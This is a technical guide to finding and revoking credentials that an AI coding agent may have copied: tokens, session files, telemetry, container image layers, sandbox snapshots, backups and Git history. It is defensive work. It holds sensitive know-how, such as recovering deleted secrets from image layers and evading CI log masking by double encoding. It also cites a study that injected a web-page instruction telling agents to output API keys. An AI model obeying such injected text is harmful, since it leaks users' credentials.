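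A pod's token can keep working briefly after the pod is deleted. Kubernetes gives the pod time to shut down, 30 seconds by default, and sets its deletion timestamp to the end of that period. If the pod's record stays in the cluster for longer, for instance because another program has to finish cleaning up, the API server rejects the token 60 seconds after the timestamp. With the default shutdown period, if an operator deletes a pod at 14:00:00, its token should therefore fail by 14:01:30.

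A copied service account token could work for months if the pod keeps running. Kubernetes documents these tokens as lasting an hour by default and replaces each one before it expires, but a sample token in *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* expires a year after its creation, with the one-hour point marked in a separate field. The API server adds the extra time by default so that older programs, which read the token only once, don't fail.

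Other services can also accept Kubernetes tokens. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, a service that doesn't check each token with the API server will continue to accept a deleted pod's token until it expires.

Developers can also request a token with `kubectl create token`. Deleting pods doesn't invalidate this token unless the developer tied it to a pod or another object. Kubernetes has no central record of these tokens and can't revoke them one at a time. An administrator can invalidate all of a service account's existing tokens by deleting the account and recreating it under the same name, but programs that use the account will then need new tokens.

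The older kind of token is stored in a Secret and has no expiry date. Kubernetes created these tokens automatically before version 1.24, and administrators can still make them by hand, often for a deployment script outside the cluster. Anyone with permission to read the Secret can copy the token. Current versions invalidate automatically created tokens after a year without use, but not those made by hand.

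This kind of token has no expiry date, but it is easier to revoke than a client certificate. Deleting its Secret with `kubectl delete secret <name>` invalidates the token without affecting other users or the certificate authority.

### The Git token and the certificate at 14:01

Both credentials still work a minute after the operator disables the agent's sign-in. If the operator does this on 4 December 2026, the Git token will work until 4 March 2027. The client certificate, if it is the one in the output above, will work until 1 December 2027.

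The Git token is the simpler of the two. The operator should have the developer delete it on the Git hosting site, then clear it from the credential helpers and any remote URLs. If the token's permissions were broad enough, the agent could have used it to add an SSH key to the account, or a deploy key, which gives access to a single repository. The operator should check both lists for keys added after 09:00.

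The operator should check the certificate for `system:masters`, then remove the permissions alice has directly and through `web-team`. The agent may also have used the certificate that morning to request service account tokens, if alice has permission to. A user who can start pods can run one under any service account in the same namespace (a subdivision of the cluster) and read that account's token from inside the pod. Permission to create and approve certificate requests is worse, because it lets a user issue a new client certificate under almost any name.

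Removing alice's bindings does not affect credentials obtained in these ways. The operator can delete unfamiliar pods and any long-lived token Secrets that alice could read, and recreate the service accounts whose tokens alice could request. Extra client certificates are harder to find because the cluster keeps no permanent record of them. If audit logging was on, the log may show the request. If it wasn't, and alice had permission to approve certificates, replacing the certificate authority is the only way to be sure that none still works.

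## Secrets written to logs, shell history and agent session records

An agent can copy a credential just by running a command that prints it. Suppose the developer in the running example cloned the project with the Git token in the repository's URL. At 10:15 the agent runs `git remote -v`, which prints the token. A minute later the token is also stored in several new places, some of them outside the workspace.

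### From the command's output to the model provider

When an agent program runs a command, it captures the output and adds it to the model's context, the text that the model works from. If the output contains an access token, the token usually enters the context too. OpenAI's Codex glossary lists tool output as part of the context, along with files and earlier messages. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how error messages, failing tests and logs go back into the context so that the agent can correct its work.

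Most models run on the provider's servers, so a token in the conversation leaves the machine with the next request. Agent programs normally send the whole conversation each time, so if the agent makes 40 more requests, the provider may receive the token 40 times. In a long conversation, the agent program replaces older messages with a summary, which may leave the token out of later requests. The summary doesn't change earlier requests or the session file, the agent program's record of the conversation on disk.

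Claude Code writes its session files in plain text under `~/.claude/projects`. According to Vaughan, these files include the contents of files the agent reads, such as `.env`. Codex keeps its session records under `~/.codex`.

The token may also reach a log server, because Codex can export telemetry, a record of its activity, to a server that the developer's organisation chooses. This export is off by default. When it is on, Codex hides the user's prompts unless told otherwise, but the record of each tool call includes a snippet of the output, according to OpenAI. The output of `git remote -v` is a couple of lines long, so the snippet could easily contain the whole token. Codex sends these records in batches and sends any that remain when it shuts down, so ending the agent normally at 14:00 can send another copy of the token.

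OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* recommends that security teams turn on telemetry because ordinary system logs show what an agent did but not why. OpenAI also makes activity logs available to Enterprise and Edu customers through its Compliance Platform.

The model provider may also store the requests, commonly for about 30 days to investigate abuse. The period depends on the type of account, and some business customers can arrange for no storage. Deleting data from the workspace does not affect these copies.

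| Copy of the token | Where it is | Can the operator delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed output | The terminal's scrollback | Yes, by clearing or closing the terminal |
| Context | The agent program's memory | Yes, by ending the program |
| Session file | The user's home directory | Yes, but backups may contain it |
| Telemetry | The organisation's log server | Only with the help of whoever runs the server |
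| Stored requests | The model provider's servers | Usually not, so they remain until the provider deletes them |

Unless the developer deletes the session file, the token can spread again after the agent program ends. If the developer resumes the conversation, the program loads the old output and sends it to the provider again.

### Stopping and deleting session files

By default, Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days, but only when someone starts it, so the files can stay indefinitely on a machine where nobody uses it any more. Setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY` to 1 before launch stops Claude Code from writing them, but the developer then can't resume those conversations. For a single unattended run, the option `--no-session-persistence` does the same.

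OpenAI says that setting `persistence = "none"` under `[history]` in Codex's `config.toml` disables local history, such as `~/.codex/history.jsonl`. Codex also keeps session files in `~/.codex/sessions`. The setting may not stop these, which a developer can check by looking for new files there. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Power-User Playbook* (2026), scripts that use `codex exec` can pass `--ephemeral` to stop Codex from writing session files.

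Limiting the size of Codex's history file is less useful for this purpose because Codex drops the oldest entries first when the file exceeds the limit. A recently printed token would be among the last removed.

According to OpenAI, Codex also has a log directory and a database for work it can resume. An optional feature called memories can make further copies of a secret, because it extracts notes from past conversations for use in later ones. By default it considers a conversation only after six idle hours, so a token printed in the morning could appear in a memory that evening if the feature is on and the session file still exists. Deleting the session file afterwards wouldn't remove the token from the memory.

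An operator shouldn't delete session files too quickly, because they are often the best record of which credentials the agent saw. This command finds files that contain a GitHub token of the common `ghp_` type:

```
$ grep -rlE 'ghp_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}' ~/.claude ~/.codex
```

The `-l` option prints only the names of matching files. The operator should still run the search from an ordinary terminal rather than through the agent, which might open a matching file and print the token again.

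Agents can expose many credentials this way without anyone attacking them. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by the news site TechRadar on 22 November, describes one incident. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file and read out the computer's variables, including live passwords. It repeatedly read entire configuration files across 10 sessions, and exposed production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. TechRadar tagged the article with a product from the security company NordLayer, so NordLayer may have been the original source. One incident can't show how often this happens, but an operator cleaning up after this one might have had to search 10 session files.

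A developer can avoid all these copies by editing the credentials file without the agent's help. Willison (2026), who was working from a phone, had Codex build a small web application for editing files so that the credentials wouldn't pass through the model.

### How often agent skills print credentials

The most detailed evidence on printed credentials comes from agent skills. A skill is a folder of instructions for an agent, often with scripts for it to run. Developers can download skills from public marketplaces. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace on 12 February 2026.

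The researchers first searched each skill for references to credentials, then checked whether its scripts passed them to functions that print, save or send data, or whether its instructions told the agent to do something similar. This left 3,156 skills. They ran each one with Claude Code in its own container and supplied mock credentials in environment variables, configuration files and command arguments. Every mock credential had a marker unique to the skill, so the researchers could trace any copy in the output, unexpected files or network traffic.

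The researchers ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on material that contained an attack, such as a web page with an instruction to output the API key. They reviewed any skill that showed signs of a leak in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the attacks. Of the 1,427 skills they reviewed, 907 sent credentials only where their stated purpose required. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked them. The reviewers judged 83 of these to be malicious and attributed the other 437 leaks to carelessness.

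The 437 careless skills had 1,371 separate issues:

| How the skill exposed the credential | Issues | Share of issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed it in logs, debug output or responses | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
| Included it in the skill's own code, documentation or configuration | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
| Passed it in command-line arguments or URLs | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Left it in shell history, temporary files, caches or Git configuration | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

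Most of the printed secrets came from debugging statements that developers had forgotten to remove. The output does little harm on the developer's own screen, but when an agent runs the script, it goes into the agent's context and probably into the session file. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and a refresh token.

Only five skills left credentials in history, caches or similar files. One of them, a skill for packaging Mac applications, wrote a private key to `/tmp/dev.key`. Chen and colleagues looked for leaks caused by the skills, using new containers with a two-minute time limit. Such copies may be more common on a developer's machine, which accumulates history and session files over months.

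The second row of the table shows why deleting a published secret isn't enough. According to the paper, 107 repositories removed hardcoded credentials after the researchers reported the affected skills. The paper also gives a fix rate of 91.6% for the hardcoded cases, which would be 98 of the 107 affected skills, so the exact number of removals is uncertain. The removed credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are separate copies of a repository under other people's accounts. GitHub doesn't pass a deletion on to forks, and their owners may not know there is anything to delete. The credentials in those forks work until someone revokes them.

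About 72% of the hardcoded cases had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages. The paper gives no comparable figure for skills without leaks, so this doesn't show that AI assistance makes hardcoding more likely.

The 3.1% figure applies to skills in one marketplace and isn't the share of agents, or of conversations, that leak a credential. The sample counts a skill with one user the same as a skill with thousands. It also leaves out everything agents do without a skill, such as running `git remote -v`. The study may also have missed some leaks, because its code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and lost track of a secret if a script copied it to another variable first.

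### Credentials saved in approved commands

An agent program can also save a credential in its settings. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs certain commands. If the developer tells it not to ask again, it saves the approved command in the project's `.claude/settings.local.json`. If the command began with `PGPASSWORD=old-secret`, the password is now in that file.

The file is meant to stay on the developer's machine. According to Anthropic, Claude Code configures Git to ignore the file when it saves a setting there, but developers who create the file by hand have to do this themselves. An ignore rule has no effect on a file that Git already tracks.

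Many of these files have become public. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that 1,122 secrets were in local settings files and another 1,160 were in version history, shared team settings files and agent transcripts committed to repositories. This breakdown is less certain than the total, because the two numbers add up to 2,282, not 2,539, and The Hacker News gives 1,122 as the number of public copies.

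The same file can reach users through a package registry. Lakera, another security company, scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). In 33 cases it contained live credentials. A rule that makes Git ignore a file doesn't always stop npm from including it in a package, because npm doesn't read Git's user-wide ignore list and skips a project's `.gitignore` if there is a separate `.npmignore`.

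An operator can check the settings file in each project and delete any approved command with a secret in it. If the project has ever been public, the secret also needs revoking.

### Codex's shell snapshots

Codex can write credentials to disk before it runs any commands. When a conversation starts, it saves a snapshot of the developer's shell, including shortcuts, functions and exported variables, as a plain text file in `~/.codex/shell_snapshots`. According to *feat: POSIX unification and snapshot sessions*, the OpenAI code change that introduced the feature, each command loads this file instead of going through the full login startup. The change also fixed a problem with missing variables and shortcuts. The feature is on by default.

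OpenAI's *fix(core) shell_snapshot multiline exports*, a later change, contains the part of the script that writes all exported variables except those on an exclusion list. According to Vaughan, the list in July 2026 contained only `PWD` and `OLDPWD`, which hold the current and previous directories. Codex saved all other exported variables, including API keys, cloud credentials and database addresses with passwords in them.

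Users reported the problem on Codex's GitHub page in issues 30971 (3 July) and 32327 (11 July). The second included a patch that would exclude well-known credential variables and any variable whose name ends in `_TOKEN`, `_SECRET`, `_PASSWORD` or `_API_KEY`. OpenAI had not fixed the problem by 20 July, when Vaughan described it. It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed it since, so developers should check the directory themselves.

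Codex's filter on child environments doesn't control what goes into the snapshot. Vaughan writes that the filter still keeps the saved credentials away from commands. But each command loads the snapshot as it starts, which could restore a variable the filter had removed. A developer who relies on the filter should test it by running `compgen -e` with snapshots on.

The snapshot can also capture secrets that a developer has tried to keep off the disk. Some developers have their shell startup files fetch credentials from a password manager. Codex runs these files when it takes the snapshot, which on a Mac can trigger an unexpected fingerprint request. If a startup file exports the credential, Codex saves it in plain text.

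OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* gives the command that turns snapshots off:

```
$ codex features disable shell_snapshot
```

This doesn't delete existing snapshots. Vaughan suggests restricting the directory's permissions so that other users can't read it, but the agent and its MCP servers normally run as the same user, so they can still read it. The operator should note which credentials are in the old files, delete the files and revoke the credentials.

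### Shell history and command-line arguments

Bash saves a history of typed commands in `~/.bash_history`, and zsh usually saves one in `~/.zsh_history`, both in plain text. If a developer once typed `export DB_PASSWORD=old-secret`, an agent that reads the history months later will find the password. The history normally doesn't include commands the agent runs, because shells save history only in interactive sessions, but those commands are in the agent's session file.

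Bash keeps new commands in memory and usually writes them to its history file when the shell exits. An operator should therefore close all other terminals before cleaning the file, because commands typed in them can be added to it when they close. Many developers set `HISTCONTROL=ignorespace`, which makes bash leave out any command that begins with a space, but this works only if they remember to type the space.

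Other interactive tools also keep histories. When an operator types an `ALTER ROLE` command to change the development server's database password, `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line tool, may save the new password in `~/.psql_history`. The tool's `\password` command avoids this by asking for the password separately.

On most Linux systems, any user can read the command-line arguments of any running process in `/proc/PID/cmdline`, including any secrets in them. If someone runs `curl -H "Authorization: Bearer $TOKEN"`, the shell history contains only `$TOKEN`, but the process list shows the real token. The token disappears from the list when `curl` ends, but security software that records every new process may keep it for months. Passing the secret through a file or standard input avoids this, if the program supports it.

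Codex can also put parts of a conversation in the process list. A developer can have it run a notification program whenever the agent finishes a turn, and Codex passes that program the user's messages and the agent's last reply as a single command-line argument. If the agent repeated a token in its reply, other users on the machine could briefly see the token.

### Log masking in continuous integration

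Continuous-integration systems automatically build and test a project whenever someone changes it. They often need credentials to do this, and they log every run. To protect the credentials, GitHub's system, GitHub Actions, replaces each secret registered with it with `***` before saving a line of output.

GitHub's masking works by comparing text, so it only catches a secret that appears in a form it recognises. These forms include a few common encodings, such as a single pass of base64, which writes data as ordinary letters and digits, but not a value that a script has encoded twice. If a tool wraps a long token across two lines, neither half matches. A secret made of several values, such as a JSON file containing a password, can leak when a script prints only the password. A token created while a job runs isn't masked unless the job registers it with GitHub for masking.

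GitHub's masking also applies only to the log. When an agent runs inside a job, the agent program captures each command's output before GitHub masks it, so any token in that output reaches the model and the session file unmasked. If the workflow saves the session file, everyone who can download it can read the token.

In March 2025, an attacker bypassed secret masking in many projects at once through `tj-actions/changed-files`, an add-on that lists the files a change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it, and most referred to it by a version label such as `v45`. The attacker had gained write access to the add-on and moved those labels to malicious code.

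On 14 March, malicious code ran in the workflows of affected public projects, even though the maintainers had not edited them and the tests still passed. During the step that lists changed files, the code searched the memory of the program that runs the job and collected the secrets held there, which could include secrets that the workflow had never given to that step. It then encoded them twice with base64 and printed them to the log, where they appeared as a long line of apparently random letters and digits.

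The secrets had been encoded twice, so GitHub did not mask them in the log. A maintainer could not find them by searching for the text of a token, and had to decode the line twice to see which secrets had leaked. Anyone signed in to GitHub could read and decode the logs of a public project, but only people with access to the repository could read those of a private one.

GitHub removed the add-on on 15 March and later restored a clean version. That stopped new leaks but didn't remove the existing logs, which GitHub keeps for 90 days by default. Maintainers had to find each run from those two days and work out what it had printed. The token GitHub creates for each job was usually no longer a concern, since it expires when the job ends, but cloud keys and package registry tokens could still work months later.

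Revoking the secrets was more urgent than deleting the log, because anyone could already have downloaded the log and the maintainer needed it to know which secrets to revoke.

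## Secrets stored in container images, snapshots and backups

Suppose the agent in the running example packages the unfinished web application as a container image at 11:30 and pushes it to a registry, a server that stores images for other machines to download. If the packaged directory included the project's `.env` file, the registry now has a copy of the database password. Killing the development server and scrubbing the workspace at 14:00 won't remove that copy.

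A container image holds the files and settings a container starts from. Like a snapshot or a backup, it can keep credentials after someone deletes them from the workspace.

### Why a deleted file stays in an image

Docker builds an image in layers by following a list of instructions called a Dockerfile. Each instruction that changes files adds a layer on top of the earlier ones. The Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry group, maintains the standard for image formats. Its *Image Layer Filesystem Changeset* describes a layer as an archive of the differences between two states of the filesystem. The archive contains every added or modified file in full. For a deleted file, it contains only a "whiteout", an empty file with a name that starts with `.wh.`, which hides the original in the layer below.

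This Dockerfile installs packages from a private npm registry, using a token in `.npmrc`:

```
FROM node:24
COPY package.json package-lock.json .npmrc /app/
RUN cd /app && npm ci
RUN rm /app/.npmrc
```

The last line deletes the token file, so a container started from this image has no `/app/.npmrc`. The layers still contain the token:

| Instruction | What its layer holds |
|---|---|
| `FROM node:24` | The operating system and Node.js, in several layers from an existing image |
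| `COPY ...` | `package.json`, `package-lock.json` and `.npmrc`, with the token in it |
| `RUN cd /app && npm ci` | The installed packages and npm's download cache |
| `RUN rm /app/.npmrc` | An empty file called `/app/.wh..npmrc` |

Anyone who has the image can unpack it and read the file from the `COPY` layer:

```
$ docker save web-app -o web-app.tar
$ tar -xf web-app.tar
$ tar -xOf blobs/sha256/<layer digest> app/.npmrc
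//registry.npmjs.org/:_authToken=npm_...
```

Combining the last two instructions into `RUN cd /app && npm ci && rm .npmrc` wouldn't help, because `COPY` has already stored the file in its own layer. Deleting a file works only if the same instruction created it, since a layer records how the filesystem differs before and after the whole instruction.

Many Dockerfiles use `COPY . /app`, which copies the entire project directory. Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, describes this as one of the most common ways `.env` files end up in images. Developers can keep `.env` and `.npmrc` out of the build by listing them in a `.dockerignore` file.

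### ENV, ARG and secret mounts

Docker also saves some values outside the layers, in the image's configuration file. The instruction `ENV DATABASE_URL=postgres://app:old-secret@db/app` sets a variable in every container started from the image, so every process there normally inherits the password. A later instruction can set the variable to an empty string, but the build history in the same file still shows the original value.

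`ARG` declares a variable whose value the developer can supply at build time, as in `docker build --build-arg NPM_TOKEN=npm_... .`. Docker records the value in the image's history beside the `RUN` instructions that follow, so `docker history --no-trunc web-app` prints it even though the finished container doesn't have the variable.

A registry provides an image's configuration separately from its layers. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can therefore search the configuration for secrets without downloading the rest of the image.

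Docker's *SecretsUsedInArgOrEnv* describes a build check that warns when the name of an `ENV` or `ARG` variable suggests sensitive data. Like Codex's automatic filter, the check relies on names, so it would probably miss the password in `DATABASE_URL`.

Docker's *Build secrets* recommends secret mounts instead. With a secret mount, BuildKit, the program that carries out Docker's builds, makes a secret available to a single instruction as a temporary file or an environment variable. The npm example becomes:

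```
FROM node:24
COPY package.json package-lock.json /app/
RUN --mount=type=secret,id=npmrc,target=/app/.npmrc \
    cd /app && npm ci
```

The developer supplies the file when starting the build:

```
$ docker build --secret id=npmrc,src=.npmrc -t web-app .
```

The mounted file doesn't become part of the layer, and the history shows the instruction without the token. But the original `.npmrc` is still in the workspace, where the agent can read it.

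A secret mount also doesn't control what a command does with the secret. If a `RUN` instruction clones a private repository with a token in the URL, Git saves the token in `.git/config`, which becomes part of the image layer. An SSH mount avoids this by letting Git log in through the developer's SSH agent.

### After an agent pushes an image

The machine that built the image keeps a copy of it and a build cache that can contain intermediate layers. Many developers use multi-stage builds, in which an early stage does the work that needs credentials and only the results are copied into the final image. This keeps the early layers out of the registry, but they can remain in the build cache until someone runs `docker builder prune`. If the agent's container uses the host's Docker service, the image and cache are on the host and remain there after the agent's container is deleted.

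Pushing an image creates a copy in the registry, and every machine that downloads the image creates another. These machines may include colleagues' laptops, test servers and Kubernetes cluster nodes. Scrubbing the workspace doesn't remove secrets from any of these copies.

A tag such as `latest` is a label that can move from one image to another. If the agent pushes a clean image under the old image's tag, new downloads using that tag get the clean version, but the old image usually stays in the registry under its digest, a hash that identifies its contents. The operator has to delete it separately.

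Other developers can also build new images on top of the old one, and these inherit its layers. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) reports that the small Linux image `alpine` has 11.8 billion downloads on Docker Hub, the largest public registry, and that images built on its layers account for roughly 71 billion more.

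Leaked credentials seem to spread much less than this. Dahlmanns and colleagues found only 95 private keys and 19 API secrets that appeared in several owners' images and could be traced to a shared base image. About 95% of the private keys they found each appeared in only one owner's images. A base image used by every team in a company could still spread a credential widely there.

### How many public images contain working credentials

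Dahlmanns and colleagues carried out the first large study of the problem, examining 337,171 images from Docker Hub and other publicly readable registries. They searched the image layers for text that looked like a credential, then tried to filter out examples and test keys. The most common match was a sample AWS key from a library's documentation, which appeared 291,949 times. After filtering, 8.5% of the images still contained secrets, including 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets.

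For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try the API secrets, so they couldn't tell how many still worked. They could check the private keys by comparing them with the public keys that servers present, which doesn't require logging in. In October 2022, 275,269 internet hosts were using 740 of the leaked keys. Many keys got into images without anyone copying them. For example, installing an SSH server generates a key, and if the server is installed during an image build, every copy of the image has the same key.

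More recent studies have tested credentials directly. For *Fresh From The Docks*, GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets, scanned about 15 million Docker Hub image configurations and 16 million layers in late 2024. It found 1.2 million unique secrets and automatically checked 500,000 of them with the relevant services, where 100,000 worked. Of the working secrets, 97% appeared only in layers, so a search of the configurations would have missed them. `ENV` accounted for 65% of the secrets in configurations.

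About 60% of the secrets that were still valid dated from before 2024, and 2,053 went back to 2020. The total is probably an undercount, because GitGuardian examined at most five tags per repository and only the smaller layers created by `COPY` and `ADD` (a similar instruction).

*Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (Pagani and Ivanov, 2026) found far fewer. The researchers, from the security company Binarly, scanned more than 90,000 Docker Hub namespaces, each holding one user's or organisation's images. Unlike GitGuardian, they covered every tag. They also searched layers individually to recover files deleted later in a build. They found 98,816 strings in recognisable credential formats and confirmed that 199 unique credentials worked by sending harmless requests to the issuing services. Of these, 81 were for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic.

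The researchers could test only some types of credential, and more than 50,000 of the strings came from just seven files of application data, so the 199 credentials can't be read as a success rate of 0.2%. Even so, Pagani and Ivanov confirmed only five AWS keys, while GitGuardian had found over 7,000. The choice of images may explain part of the difference. Binarly concentrated on popular projects, large companies and organisations that reward people for reporting security problems, where someone may already have found the easy leaks. GitGuardian tried to cover as much of Docker Hub as it could.

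Even a few working credentials can do a lot of damage. Two of the GitHub tokens, found in development images for the Apache projects Doris and Impala, had no expiry date and could have let an attacker change source code. Another token gave administrative access to 27 organisations' accounts with Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure.

Testing credentials later can also miss some that worked when the image was first published. Pagani and Ivanov found images containing job tokens from GitLab, a code-hosting service. These tokens expire when an automated build job finishes, but the jobs pushed the image before they ended. Anyone watching for new releases could have used the token until then, and each new build exposes a new one.

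Unverified scanner reports are a poor measure of how many live credentials container images contain. Kapelinski and colleagues ran TruffleHog, a widely used scanner, on the 52,895 Docker Hub images with the most downloads, including downloads of images built on them. It reported at least one secret in 76.9% of these images. The researchers then classified a random sample of 1,100 reports by hand and judged only three to be plausible live credentials. About 60% were package checksums and other operating system data. However, TruffleHog produced 4.9 million reports in all, so the same rate would give about 13,000 reports of plausible live credentials, although many could be repeats of the same secret.

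People who notice a leak often delete the secret without revoking it. Morag, a researcher at the security company Flare, identified 10,456 images uploaded to Docker Hub in November 2025 that contained exposed keys. About a quarter of the developers removed the secret within a day or two. Morag also reports that 75% didn't revoke the key, though it isn't clear whether this means 75% of all the developers or of those who removed the secret. Anyone who had downloaded the earlier image could still use a key that hadn't been revoked.

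### Paused sandboxes and memory snapshots

Many agents work in rented sandboxes, which the provider can pause and resume. E2B, one such provider, saves a sandbox's memory as well as its files when a developer pauses it. Resuming the sandbox restores the running processes and their variables, according to E2B's *Sandbox persistence*. E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely and has no option to delete them automatically after a set time.

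Suppose the agent in the running example worked in an E2B sandbox, which someone paused at 13:00 on 4 December. An operator who looks for leftover processes at 14:00 finds no development server, because nothing in the sandbox is running. Three weeks later, a colleague connects to the sandbox, which automatically resumes in about a second. The development server continues where it stopped, with the database password still in its environment. The AWS keys have expired by then, but the Git token remains valid for more than two months. If the operator changed the database password in December, the server can't open new connections with the old one.

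A memory snapshot saves credentials that programs deliberately keep off the disk, such as those in Git's `cache` helper or an SSH agent. It may also contain secrets that programs have finished using but not overwritten.

Developers can make E2B save only the files instead by setting `keepMemory` to `false` in JavaScript. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* explains that resuming such a snapshot reboots the sandbox, so the old processes and their environment variables are gone. Credentials in files remain, and a startup script can load them again.

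*Persistence*, by Daytona, another sandbox provider, distinguishes more kinds of saved state. A cold snapshot contains only files, while a hot snapshot also contains memory. A sandbox fork is a running duplicate of the whole virtual machine.

| Saved state | Files | Memory | What happens to it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B paused sandbox | Yes | Yes, unless turned off | Remains until someone kills it |
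| Daytona stopped container | Yes | No | Moves to object storage after seven days and remains until someone deletes it |
| Daytona paused virtual machine | Yes | Yes | Remains until someone deletes it |
| Daytona cold snapshot | Yes | No | Remains after someone deletes the original sandbox |
| Daytona hot snapshot | Yes | Yes | Remains after someone deletes the original sandbox |
| Daytona sandbox fork | Yes | Yes | Runs independently of the original |
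| Daytona volume | Only data written to it | No | Remains after someone deletes the sandbox |

Daytona automatically pauses a virtual machine after 60 minutes without activity unless the developer changes the setting. E2B kills a sandbox by default when its time runs out, but developers can set it to pause instead.

Snapshots can also copy the same credentials into many sandboxes. A developer may sign in to several services once, save a snapshot and start every new agent from it to avoid signing in again. If one agent misbehaves, revoking its credentials also cuts off the other agents' access, and deleting its sandbox doesn't remove the credentials from the snapshot.

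An operator should ask the provider for a list of paused sandboxes, snapshots, forks and volumes as well as running sandboxes. Daytona doesn't allow deleting a sandbox while it has active forks, so the operator has to delete the forks first. It is better to revoke the credentials before resuming a sandbox for inspection, because its processes start running again immediately.

### Saved environments for cloud agents

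Agent programs that run on their developer's servers also have saved states. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each Claude Code cloud session copies the variables from a saved environment once, when it starts, so removing an API key from the environment doesn't affect running sessions. Archiving the environment doesn't stop those sessions, and Anthropic provides no way to delete it. Anthropic advises against putting credentials in an environment because everyone who uses it can read them.

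Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Environments* (2026) reports that Codex's cloud version keeps a prepared container for up to 12 hours and restores it for later tasks. The saved container includes any secret that a setup script has left in a file, so a registry token in npm's configuration could be available to agents on several tasks.

### Disk backups

Backup software copies files on a schedule and commonly keeps old versions for weeks or months. Suppose the developer's laptop backs up the home directory every night at 02:00, and the 4 December backup contains the kubeconfig and any saved Git login. If the operator deletes both from the laptop at 14:00 that day, the backup still contains them. On a Mac, Time Machine also keeps hourly snapshots on the laptop's own disk for about a day.

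Some backups copy the disk's raw blocks instead of individual files, as is usual for virtual machines. These backups can preserve a deleted file if nothing has overwritten it, because deleting a file normally marks its space as free without erasing the contents.

An operator may not be able to remove a credential from a backup. Many organisations prevent anyone from changing recent backups so that ransomware can't destroy them, and removing one token wouldn't be worth deleting a whole backup anyway. Restoring a backup is also risky because it brings back deleted files. If the developer's laptop breaks in January and a technician restores the December backup, any credential that the operator deleted but didn't revoke can be used again from the restored laptop, unless it has expired.

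### Secrets in Git history

Git keeps every committed version of a file. If an agent commits `.env` by mistake and deletes it in the next commit, the file disappears from the project directory, but anyone with the repository can still read it:

```
$ git log --all --oneline -- .env
9f3c2ab Remove .env
41d07e8 Add server settings
$ git show 41d07e8:.env
DB_PASSWORD=old-secret
```

The first command lists the commits that changed `.env` on any branch. Searching by file name is safer than searching for the password, which would put the password in the shell history. The second command prints the file from the earlier commit.

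A normal clone includes the full history, so each colleague who cloned the repository also has the password. A clone made with `--depth 1` includes only the latest commit, which is often enough for an agent's task and prevents the agent from finding secrets in old commits on the machine.

If the agent hasn't pushed the commit, `git commit --amend` can replace it with one that leaves out the file. Git usually keeps the original commit on the machine for at least 30 days. The `git log` command above may not show it because it is no longer on any branch, but `git reflog` lists it.

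Once the agent has pushed the commit, the developer has to rewrite the repository's history to remove the file. `git filter-repo` creates new versions of the affected commits without the file, and the developer then replaces the history on the hosting site. Colleagues have to discard their old clones, or one of them may push the old commits again. GitHub can still show an old commit to anyone with its identifier until GitHub's support staff remove it, and forks keep their own copies.

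Git history can also end up in a container image. `COPY . /app` copies the project's `.git` directory unless `.dockerignore` excludes it, so an image built from the latest, clean commit may still contain a deleted password. Pagani and Ivanov found a GitHub token in the `.git/config` file of a public image from a major semiconductor company, and the token gave access to private repositories.

Rewriting history can take a team several hours, and anyone who has a copy of the password can still use it during that time. The operator should therefore change the password first. The team can then decide whether removing the old one from the history is worth the disruption.

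## How completely a workspace can be scrubbed

By 14:00 in the running example, the database password may be in the project's `.env` file, the development server's memory, the agent's session file, a container image and an old Git commit. To scrub the workspace, an operator has to find every copy, delete it beyond recovery, and show that none is left.

### How scanners recognise a secret

A secret scanner searches files for text that looks like a credential. The simplest method is to look for a known format, such as GitHub's `ghp_` prefix or the `AKIA` at the start of AWS's long-term keys. A scanner does this with a regular expression, a pattern that specifies which characters may appear where.

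Many secrets have no such prefix, so scanners also measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the string made up of character *i*, the entropy in bits per character is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

One repeated letter scores 0, and 32 different characters score 5. The example's password, `old-secret`, scores about 3.1, which is low enough for many scanners to ignore. Harmless text can score higher. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of `ThisIsAReallyLongString`, which scores about 4.1, almost the same as a random-looking 47-character string.

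Betterleaks, a scanner released in early 2026, replaces entropy with a method borrowed from language models. It splits each string into chunks that are common in ordinary text, according to Help Net Security's *Betterleaks*. Natural language splits into a few long chunks, while a random key splits into many short ones. Rice, who leads the project, reports that this method found 98.6% of the secrets in a public test set, compared with 70.4% for entropy.

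Some scanners also verify a suspected credential by sending a harmless request to the service that seems to have issued it. If the service accepts the request, the credential still works. This removes most false alarms, but the scanner needs a test for that type of credential and a network connection to the service. It often has neither for a password to a database inside a company's network. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 46% of critical leaked secrets have no such test.

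### What hides a secret from a scanner

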